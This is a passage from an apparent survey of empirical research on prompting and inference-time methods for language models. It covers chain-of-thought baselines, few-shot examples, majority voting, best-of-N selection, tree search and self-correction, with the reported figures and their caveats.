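The Wharton study also had a third condition, in which the researchers asked the question with no instruction about how to answer. In most cases, the models still wrote some reasoning. Asking for only the answer suppresses this reasoning, so part of the gain measured for step-by-step prompts over answer-only prompts comes from restoring it. Users who don't ask for only the answer should expect a smaller gain from step-by-step prompts, or none.

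The opposite error occurs when a model reasons even though it was asked for a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. To see how much this matters, they got direct answers from 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in two ways. For the requested answer, they asked for the final answer without any working. For the forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

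When asked for only the answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43 percent of GSM8K questions. Telling them not to show working "under any circumstances" reduced this only to about a third. Nearly two thirds of the long GSM8K answers contained reasoning. Long answers were also correct much more often than forced ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they were correct 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9 percent for answers with a step-by-step prompt.

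A simple formula describes the effect. Let $w$ be the share of requested answers that are long, $C$ the accuracy with chain of thought and $F$ the accuracy of forced answers. If long answers are about as good as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones about as good as forced ones, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1-w)(C-F).$$

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode switched off, wrote long answers to 79 percent of the MATH-500 questions. Its gain over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 over requested ones. The measured gain was 2.7. Someone who saw only the smaller figure might conclude that reasoning barely helps this model, when in fact it was already reasoning in the baseline. (The formula works less well where answers are long for other reasons. It failed on HotpotQA, where many answers are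 long names.)

The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. The forced baseline comes closer to measuring what written reasoning contributes, although cutting a model off can disturb it in other ways. The requested baseline is useful for predicting the results a user will get by sending that exact request. For a user who normally just asks the question, a comparison with the model's default behaviour is more useful than either.

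The choice of baseline may also help explain why studies differ on which models benefit from chain of thought. In Ariel and colleagues' table of earlier studies, Wei and colleagues report that it helps only very large models, while the Wharton group reports that it helps older and smaller ones most. When Ariel and colleagues compared pairs of models, switching the baseline changed which model gained more in about one pair in five. They also checked eight series of models that came in several sizes. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven series with the requested baseline but in only four with the forced one. On a set of logic and language tasks, larger models gained more in six series with the requested baseline and in all eight with the forced one, so the direction of the bias varies. Differences in training may also contribute to the disagreement, because current small models,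 unlike the models of 2022, have often been trained on worked solutions.

Preet and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running everything under one protocol. They tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets and reported results separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Eight non-reasoning models averaged 48.3 percent accuracy when asked directly. Five different prompts that asked for reasoning raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences between the five were too small to be significant. One had the model write its own practice questions first, and another had it draw up a plan, but neither reliably beat "Let me think step by step".

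In four models with reasoning switched on, the same five prompts changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Having the model write a background document before answering lowered accuracy by about three points. Switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, more than any prompt did, but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. The direct questions asked only for a bare answer, so the four-point gains may be underestimates. But two independent teams find that asking a reasoning model to reason adds little or nothing.

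### When examples lower the score

Worked examples can give worse results than no examples when a model already writes good solutions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GSM8K. They took examples at random from the dataset's training problems, as developers often do when they report scores. They also tried examples whose solutions the model had written itself. The table gives the best score for each kind of example across the numbers of examples tried.

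| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | The model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model its developer tuned for mathematics, lost almost ten points when its prompt included examples from the dataset. Llama, a general-purpose model, gained 13. The researchers think that dataset examples lead a model to write in an unfamiliar style and format, which distracts it from the problem. The last column supports this, since most of Mathstral's loss disappeared when the examples were in its own style.

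Llama's answer to one question shows why it still needed a prompt. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after a spill, Llama began with "16 liters", worked out the correct answer of 15, then continued and ended back at 16. It had, in effect, put its reasoning after its answer, an order that did not help in the ablation by Wei and colleagues. A prompt that puts the reasoning first fixes this, and Mathstral already worked in that order.

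None of these three is a reasoning model like o1, but the same thing can happen with reasoning models. According to the table by Ariel and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported that few-shot prompting consistently made the model perform worse, and they recommended asking the question without examples.

Ariel and colleagues' own experiment suggests one reason why examples can hurt. They showed models five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the real one. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested, but raised it by 2.9 points when answers were forced. They also cut the share of long replies from 44 to 4 percent. The examples helped the models somewhat with the task, but also taught them to answer without working through the problem, which lowered accuracy by more than the help raised it.

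Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested what worked examples add to an instruction to reason step by step. Stronger models, such as the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 series, usually scored no higher with eight examples than with none, however the researchers selected the examples. Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 or a stronger Qwen model made better examples but still gave little or no advantage over the instruction alone. In most cases, replacing words in the examples with "XXX" did not lower the score much. Even after the researchers corrected for differences in answer format, older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B did score higher with examples, probably because they still needed demonstrations of how to work through a solution.

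Results on programming are less consistent. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, had pairs of older and newer models write 195 Python functions and checked the code with tests. Two input-output examples helped GPT-3.5 Turbo solve about eight more tasks on average, but GPT-4o only about two more. An instruction to reason step by step helped neither model. Yet Mistral-Large gained about nine tasks from examples, and GPT-4o gained about eight from a prompt that contrasted right and wrong reasoning. The study describes Qwen2.5 as still benefiting substantially from examples, but with them the model solved five more tasks in one run, one more in another and one fewer in the third. With so few tasks, differences of this size are hard to tell from chance.

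### Expert personas

Experiments have found little sign that giving the model a role, as in "You are an experienced physicist", makes its answers more accurate, though many prompting guides advise it. A role adds no facts or working, but it could still help if it steered the model towards the kind of text experts write. In a 2024 study included in the table by Ariel and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues tried personas on models of different sizes and found no significant effect in most cases.

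Preet and colleagues tested a step-by-step prompt that told the model to reason as a reliability engineer. Models without reasoning scored 52.5 percent with it and 52.7 percent with the plain step-by-step prompt. With reasoning switched on, models scored 70.3 percent with the engineer prompt and 70.8 percent when asked directly. The test is imperfect because a reliability engineer is an odd person to ask about medicine, one of the subjects covered. In code generation, an earlier study that Rudyk and colleagues partly replicated found that a persona had no significant effect on whether the code worked. The persona did make the code more like that of human programmers, with fewer signs of poor style. A persona may therefore be a reasonable way to ask for a certain style, even if it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

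### Wording, order and scoring

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. Accuracy was 78.7 percent with "Let's think step by step", 57.5 percent with "Let's think" and 18.8 percent with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about the same as with no sentence. In few-shot prompts, the order of the examples can also matter. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews from 54.3 to 93.4 percent, when guessing would give about 50. Order mattered much less in their own experiments, but who wrote the examples sometimes mattered. On a coin-flip tracking task, accuracy was 99.6 percent with one person's worked examples and 71.4 percent with another's.

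Wording still affects newer models, although averages over many prompts are stable. Ariel and colleagues used 24 randomly drawn templates for each condition. When they compared two models using two templates with the same baseline, the same model gained more from chain of thought under both templates in 92 to 96 percent of pairs.

The program that extracts the answer can distort results even more than the prompt does. In the experiment by Pushkin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0 percent with one example when a simple rule looked for the answer after a special marker, and 86.9 percent when a further prompt asked the model to state its final answer. The model could solve the problems but had not copied the marker. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1 percent under the simple rule, so using that rule alone would have made the extra examples appear to improve mathematical ability by 78 points.

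Cheng and colleagues found the same kind of fault in widely used evaluation software. The software took the last number in a reply as the answer, although the prompt required the answer to be in a box. This mostly lowered the scores of prompts without examples, and once the researchers fixed it, those prompts scored higher than prompts with examples. For one technique in *ReasonLab*, the score changed by more than 30 points depending on whether the program read the first or the last answer in the reply.

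Kojima and colleagues report a similar case in one of the founding papers. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some inference. But when they used a different cue for the final answer, adding the same sentence lowered accuracy from 54.3 to 52.3 percent. The original score of 12.7 percent was far below what guessing would achieve, probably because of the format. The arithmetic results hardly changed with the other cue.

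Rudyk and colleagues replicated an earlier study with the same model, tasks and basic prompt, but GPT-4o scored 42.3 percent instead of the original 47.7. This 5.4-point difference is larger than the gain from adding examples to the prompt in either study, so a gain of two or three points from one prompt in one run is weak evidence that a technique works.

### What prompts can still add

Prompts help most reliably when they give the model information it would otherwise lack. In the study that Rudyk and colleagues replicated, the two additions that clearly improved the code were a function's signature, which lists its name and expected inputs, and a pair of input-output examples. Both provide details about the task that a short description may leave out. An instruction to think step by step and a persona had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

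Relevant examples can also give a model information about a particular codebase or language. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compared fixed examples with ones that a program retrieved for each task. Retrieved examples significantly improved results in Java, particularly for larger models, but didn't significantly improve any model's results in Python. Stronger models may therefore sometimes benefit more from examples than weaker ones, perhaps because a model has to be fairly capable to use unfamiliar code.

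An example can also show the model what format to use. If a program will read the reply, a single sample of the desired output can prevent failures like Qwen's missing marker. The sample is worth testing, though, because it could also discourage reasoning, as bare answers did on GSM8K. Worked examples are also less effective on problems longer than the examples, and a program may be better than a person at finding the best wording for a particular model.

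Smaller models often gain more from guidance, but not all of them do. *VeriInteresting* (2026) found that structured prompts for writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, helped small code-specialised models most and made less difference to commercial ones. The exceptions were two models with extra training on Verilog problems, which did well when the prompt asked only for the code and got worse when it also asked them to follow a structure, rewrite the specification or explain their reasoning.

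## Experiments on many attempts and choosing among them

A developer can run the same prompt many times. This only helps if the attempts differ, so developers usually set the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model picks each token, above zero. At zero the model picks the most probable token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding. To get one result from the attempts, the program can pick the most common answer, use a verifier to choose, or drop unpromising attempts before the model finishes them.

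### Estimating pass@k

To measure pass@10, a researcher could make ten attempts at each task and note whether any is correct, but the result would be noisy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses more attempts than it needs and averages over every way of picking $k$ of them. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that task is

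$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. The fraction is therefore the chance that all $k$ chosen attempts are wrong. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Using the measured success rate $c/n$ as $p$ in the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75 percent, and a researcher makes two attempts. Neither is correct a quarter of the time, one is correct half the time, and both are correct a quarter of the time. The estimator gives 0, 100 and 100 percent in these cases, for a weighted average of 75. The simpler formula gives 0, 75 and 100 percent, for a weighted average of 62.5.

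The estimator assumes independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting a single program's test cases as its $n$ attempts, because passing many tests is different from succeeding on many attempts.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest way to choose among attempts. They sampled many solutions to the same problem with a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples, this raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5 percent with one greedy solution to 74.4 percent. A much weaker model with 20 billion weights went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution made almost no difference (74.1 percent).

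Voting picks the right answer whenever that answer is more common than any other, even if it gets less than half the votes. The table gives the approximate chance that a vote is right on two imaginary problems. On the first, the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25 percent.

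| Problem | 1 sample | 40 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 40%, wrong answers scattered | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Right answer 30%, one wrong answer 45% | 30% | 13% | 4% |

On the second problem, more votes make the result worse. Ten attempts still have about a 97 percent chance ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) of including at least one right answer, which a perfect verifier would find but a vote would usually discard.

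Real models often show the pattern in the second row. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 samples with single samples on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for one small model and 66 percent for another. Their overall scores need not have fallen, because a question that a model gets right 10 percent of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one at 55 percent can gain 45. But a user who cares about a particular hard question can't assume that a vote is safer than a single answer.

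Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, but two correct patches or two good essays rarely contain the same text. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) avoids this problem by running several chains of reasoning, then averaging their probabilities for each token of a single shared answer. The method improved on a single chain in open-ended tasks, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

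### Coverage and selection

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took repeated sampling much further, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage kept growing on almost every model and task. For most of them, a curve of the form

$$\text{coverage} \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

fitted well, where $k$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar amount of coverage. There were exceptions. The Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, did not solve a single problem from a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts.

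On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Five attempts with DeepSeek also solved more issues for less money than one attempt with GPT-4o, 29.6 percent for about \$11 compared with 24.0 percent for \$39. The figures for repeated attempts count an issue as solved if any patch passes the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug would not have those tests, so these figures are an upper limit on what a user could get from the same attempts.

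The mathematics results show a large gap between producing a right answer and picking it out. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right sample, was 98.4 percent. They tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with votes weighted by the reward model's scores. None of these methods answered more than 41.4 percent of the problems correctly. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage by more than 15 points but the best method's score by less than one.

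Some of the right answers could have been lucky guesses, which no verifier could have recognised. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that ended in the right answer. The reasoning was valid in more than 90 percent of them, so most of these solutions contained evidence that a better selector could have used.

### Best-of-N with a model as judge

In best-of-N sampling, the model makes $N$ attempts, a verifier scores each one, and the program returns the attempt with the highest score. For a formal proof, the verifier can be a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs. Most tasks have no verifier this reliable, so developers often use another model call to judge the attempts.

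Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, split the judging into two jobs. A critic looks at each patch separately and rejects those it considers wrong. A comparator then looks at the remaining patches in pairs, several times per pair, and the program returns the patch that wins the most pairings. Their theory bounds the chance that this fails by

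$$(1-\alpha)^k + k^2 e^{-\beta m - 2r\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the chance that none of $k$ attempts is good, if each is good with probability $\alpha$. The second term, the risk of choosing a bad attempt, shrinks as the program makes more critic calls per attempt ($m$) and more comparisons per pair ($r$). The critic rejects a bad attempt with probability $\beta$, and the comparator prefers a good attempt to a bad one with probability $\tfrac12 + \sigma$.

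So even a poor judge is enough in theory, but it can take many votes. A comparator that is right 70 percent of the time needs about 15 votes to be right 95 percent of the time, and one that is right 55 percent of the time needs about 270. Both figures assume the votes are independent, but a real model may make the same mistake about a patch every time it reads it. If the judge has no information about which attempt is better, repetition doesn't help.

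Two other studies report results for coding agents. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) selected among eight attempts by an agent. Its figures below are from before the agent was trained. *FunDM* (2026) asked a model to read eight recorded runs of an agent on each of 100 tasks and predict which runs would pass hidden tests. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between one attempt and full coverage that the selector closed.

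| Study | One attempt (%) | Any of eight correct (%) | Selected attempt correct (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 78 |
| *FunDM*, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54.9 | 100 | 74 | 42 |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | 31.9 | 46.7 | 33.5 | 11 |

The coverage of 100 percent in *FunDM* is artificial, since the study used only tasks with both passing and failing runs. The last row is more worrying, because eight times the work gained less than two points. The information given to the judge partly explains such differences. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed the comparator more of the code repository, using the same set of patches by another model, its accuracy rose from 54 to 59 percent and the share of the gap it closed rose from 24 to 40 percent.

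### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests are usually better judges of code than models are, but they can pass a wrong program, such as the shop patch that corrects only one order. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how such errors affect a program that samples until an attempt passes. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and MBPP, a similar set. The benchmarks' original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether the code was correct.

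Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, and $f$ the chance that it is wrong but passes. With unlimited attempts, the program eventually returns something that passes, and the chance that it is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p}{p+f}.$$

If $p$ is 20 percent and $f$ is 10 percent, this is 67 percent, however much the developer spends. A stronger model that is right 75 percent of the time on its first attempt does better than that. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false positives, and that many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget. In one false positive, a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list converted decimals to integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

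They then added a penalty for wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing function. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, and zero for some, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. This is because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

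The formula applies to any verifier that makes such mistakes, but the numbers come from short functions, models from 2024 or earlier, and tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues expect that tests written by a model could make the problem worse. Tests can also reject correct programs, which makes more attempts necessary but does not set the same limit. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected solutions known to be correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same code, so a wrong patch could sometimes pass with enough attempts.

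### Tree of Thoughts

With the methods so far, the model finishes every attempt before anything judges it. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4 judge partial solutions instead. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution takes three steps:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
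2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

At each step, GPT-4 proposes several next equations. It then labels each resulting set of numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five best sets for the next step. This is breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all the current options one step further before going deeper.

| Method | Games solved (%) |
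|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4 |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9 |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen by a perfect checker | 49 |
| Tree search, keeping one option per step | 45 |
| Tree search, keeping five options per step | 74 |

About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, because no combination of the remaining numbers could make 24. A complete attempt wastes two more steps after such a failure, while the search can abandon it immediately. However, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search needs about 280 model calls per game, four for each of about 70 partial solutions.

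Yao and colleagues also used a search that returns to an earlier point when it gets stuck. On small crosswords, GPT-4 got 15.6 percent of the words right with a chain of thought, 60 percent with the search, and 20 percent when the search could not go back. GPT-4's judgements were again a weak point. It took some correct words for mistakes because they were so rare.

The researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4 was bad at them. A simple version of the method raised its score only from 86 to 90 percent on GSM8K and from 82 to 83 percent on StrategyQA. Search over partial solutions seems to help most when early mistakes are common, ruin the solution and are easy to recognise. A conventional program can solve the Game of 24 by trying every combination, so the result is more useful as evidence about how to organise model calls than about how to solve such puzzles. Programs can also use voting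 at every step of a long task, where errors would otherwise accumulate.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

By 2024, several research groups had built agents that search, debug or reflect on their mistakes, and reported high scores on HumanEval. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these agents call the model many times, and that repeated calls alone can raise the score. They compared three such agents with much simpler programs. "Retry" runs GPT-4 up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests in the task description. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure.

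| Program | Accuracy (%) | Cost for all 164 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | \$1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | \$2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | \$2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | \$0.27 |
| LDB (debugs the code as it runs) | 93.3 | \$6.36 |
| Reflexion (writes notes on its failures) | 87.8 | \$3.90 |
| LATS (searches a tree of attempts) | 88.0 | \$134.50 |

The warming program was about as accurate as the best agent for less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was no more accurate than a single attempt. The papers on these agents had not compared them with retries, so they could not show that search or reflection caused the scores. These techniques might still help on harder tasks, as Kapoor and colleagues note. HumanEval tasks are short, and GPT-4 already solved nine in ten of them.

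Later studies have given mixed results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven methods, including some that revise an answer, with majority voting, using the same number of tokens for each. None beat voting in any of the four settings, and in six comparisons the method did significantly worse than voting. But the models had only 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and small models are poor at evaluating their own work.

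*PANINI-DR* (2026) is a counterexample. It compared its harness for research questions with repeated runs of a simpler research agent called SLEUTH. One SLEUTH run answered 61.3 percent of 150 questions correctly, and a vote over eight runs answered 64.7 percent. The full harness reached 73.3 percent with slightly less computation. With so few questions, the harness's true lead could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. However, voting accuracy had already peaked at seven runs, so more runs were unlikely to close the gap. Retries are much less effective without a way to check answers, and SLEUTH had no equivalent of HumanEval's example tests.

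### Sampling from reasoning models

Reasoning models already try several approaches within one long answer, but recent experiments suggest that sampling more answers still helps on tasks the model often fails, particularly when there is a good way to choose among the answers. It helps little on tasks the model nearly always gets right.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) shows how small the gains from repeated sampling can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98 percent of MATH-500 problems with one sample and 99.6 percent with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 samples, or one question out of 250. Another model call picked the most consistent answer, so this was not quite a majority vote. These benchmarks are too easy to show whether sampling helps with harder problems.

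The effect of reasoning itself on voting is also hard to isolate, because reasoning models differ from other models in their training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The study drew eight samples per problem from two sizes of the model on five benchmarks.

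With reasoning on, wrong answers agreed more often in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38 to 51 percent. This makes real problems more like the second row of the voting table. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average.

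These effects roughly cancelled out. In a wider comparison of four reasoning and four non-reasoning models, voting added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the non-reasoning models. In both cases, this closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. On the other benchmarks, voting closed 16 percent of the gap for reasoning models and 9 percent for non-reasoning models. So voting worked no worse with reasoning models, but they often had less room to improve. Eight samples still took about eight times as much compute as one.

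Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) took votes over 20 answers to difficult questions about images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 49.0 to 53.7 percent and GPT-5's from 36.0 to 38.0. When GPT-5 also had a drawing tool, voting appeared to lower its score from 40.3 to 36.7 percent, though scores varied enough between runs that this could be chance. Sunkaraneni and colleagues got a nine-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano, a small reasoning model, by judging the attempts instead of taking a vote.

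Several groups have tried to improve on majority voting. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, and none was significantly better than a plain vote for any model on any benchmark. Weighted votes of all kinds gave the same answer as plain ones 98.5 percent of the time. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) confirms that longer chains of thought are more often wrong and builds a voting rule on this, though length was one of the signs Althoubi tested. Having a model reason about the attempts looks more promising. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a second round of reasoning over 16 attempts consistently beat majority voting and could recover right answers that only a minority of the attempts had reached.

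A user with a fixed budget could also use it for one longer attempt. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three reasoning models on a 2025 mathematics competition. All three did better with voting over independent attempts than with a series of attempts in which the model could build on its earlier ones.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that the choice between voting over many attempts and thinking longer in one depends on how often attempts fail together. In its main example, a single attempt fails 16 percent of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce this only to 8 percent. If failures are independent, a vote over enough attempts is almost always right. If a fifth of the risk is shared, so that all attempts succeed or fail together, voting can't reduce the failure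 rate below about 3 percent, which is still better than thinking longer. If half is shared, voting can't reduce it below slightly more than 8 percent, so one long attempt is better.

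## Experiments on feedback, self-correction and debate

Voting and best-of-N sampling choose among finished attempts. A program can instead return an attempt to the model with comments and prompt it for a better one. The comments may come from the model itself, from a tool such as a test suite or a search engine, or from other copies of the model. The source matters a lot, because a model can't usefully comment on a mistake it can't detect.

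### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one model write a draft, criticise it, and rewrite it using the criticism. The prompt for each rewrite includes all earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop stops after four rounds, or sooner if the model finds nothing more to change. In one example, the draft adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. The model criticises this as slow and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which it then uses in the rewrite.

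The method worked well on tasks without a single right answer. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply to its first one in 74.6 percent of dialogues. Specific criticism helped more than generic criticism. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 percent with specific criticism, 31.2 percent with generic criticism and 0 with none.

On GSM8K, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT gained just as little. Its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the problems, although it had solved only about 75 percent, so it must have given that feedback on at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points.

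### Reflexion

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent makes a complete attempt at a task, writes a note on what went wrong, and reads that note before trying again. It keeps at most its last three notes. In one task from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should find the lamp before the mug. The second attempt succeeded in three actions. Only the lamp's location helped, because the agent ignored its own advice about the order.

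With these notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials, 22 percentage points more than an agent that started again without them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it did not improve after four trials, and its notes were unhelpful.

For programming tasks, the model also writes its own tests and runs them. Shinn and colleagues evaluated the method on 50 hard problems in Rust, removing each part in turn.

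| Runs its own tests | Writes reflections | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 52 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 68 |

Eight points is only four problems, so chance could explain much of this. But a plausible cause of the result in the second row is that, without tests, the agent could not tell when its code was already right and kept editing. Poor tests also do harm. On MBPP, 16 percent of the Python programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1 percent, three points less than GPT-4 without it. On HumanEval, Reflexion scored 91 percent against GPT-4's 80, although a later comparison by Kapoor and colleagues found that it scored slightly lower than a single attempt.

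### Stopping when the answer is right

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the Reflexion program compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry if it was wrong. A user with a new question has no correct answer to compare against. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the gain from such retries depends on having the correct answer. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the program checked the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. One of the test sets was CommonSenseQA, which asks everyday questions with five answer options.

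| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | Program stops at the right answer (%) | Model decides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, the score can't fall, because the program never revises a right answer. The score can also rise without self-correction. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options on the CommonSenseQA questions it first got wrong, two more guesses would have found the right answer half the time, raising its score from 75.8 to about 88 percent.

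Without the key, the model can also spoil right answers. If its accuracy is $p$, and a review fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and breaks a share $b$ of its right ones, the new accuracy is

$$p + (1-p)f - pb.$$

If a model is 90 percent accurate, revising its answers raises its score only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it switched, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For example, it correctly worked out that two yogurts a day, at four for \$5, cost \$75 over 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it said it had made a mistake. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, including one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect, but none raised its score.

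Some earlier gains came from a weak first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback step looked for missing ones. Repeated feedback and revision raised coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the same kind of model covered 81.8 percent of the concepts on the first attempt, and feedback and revision then lowered this to 75.1 percent.

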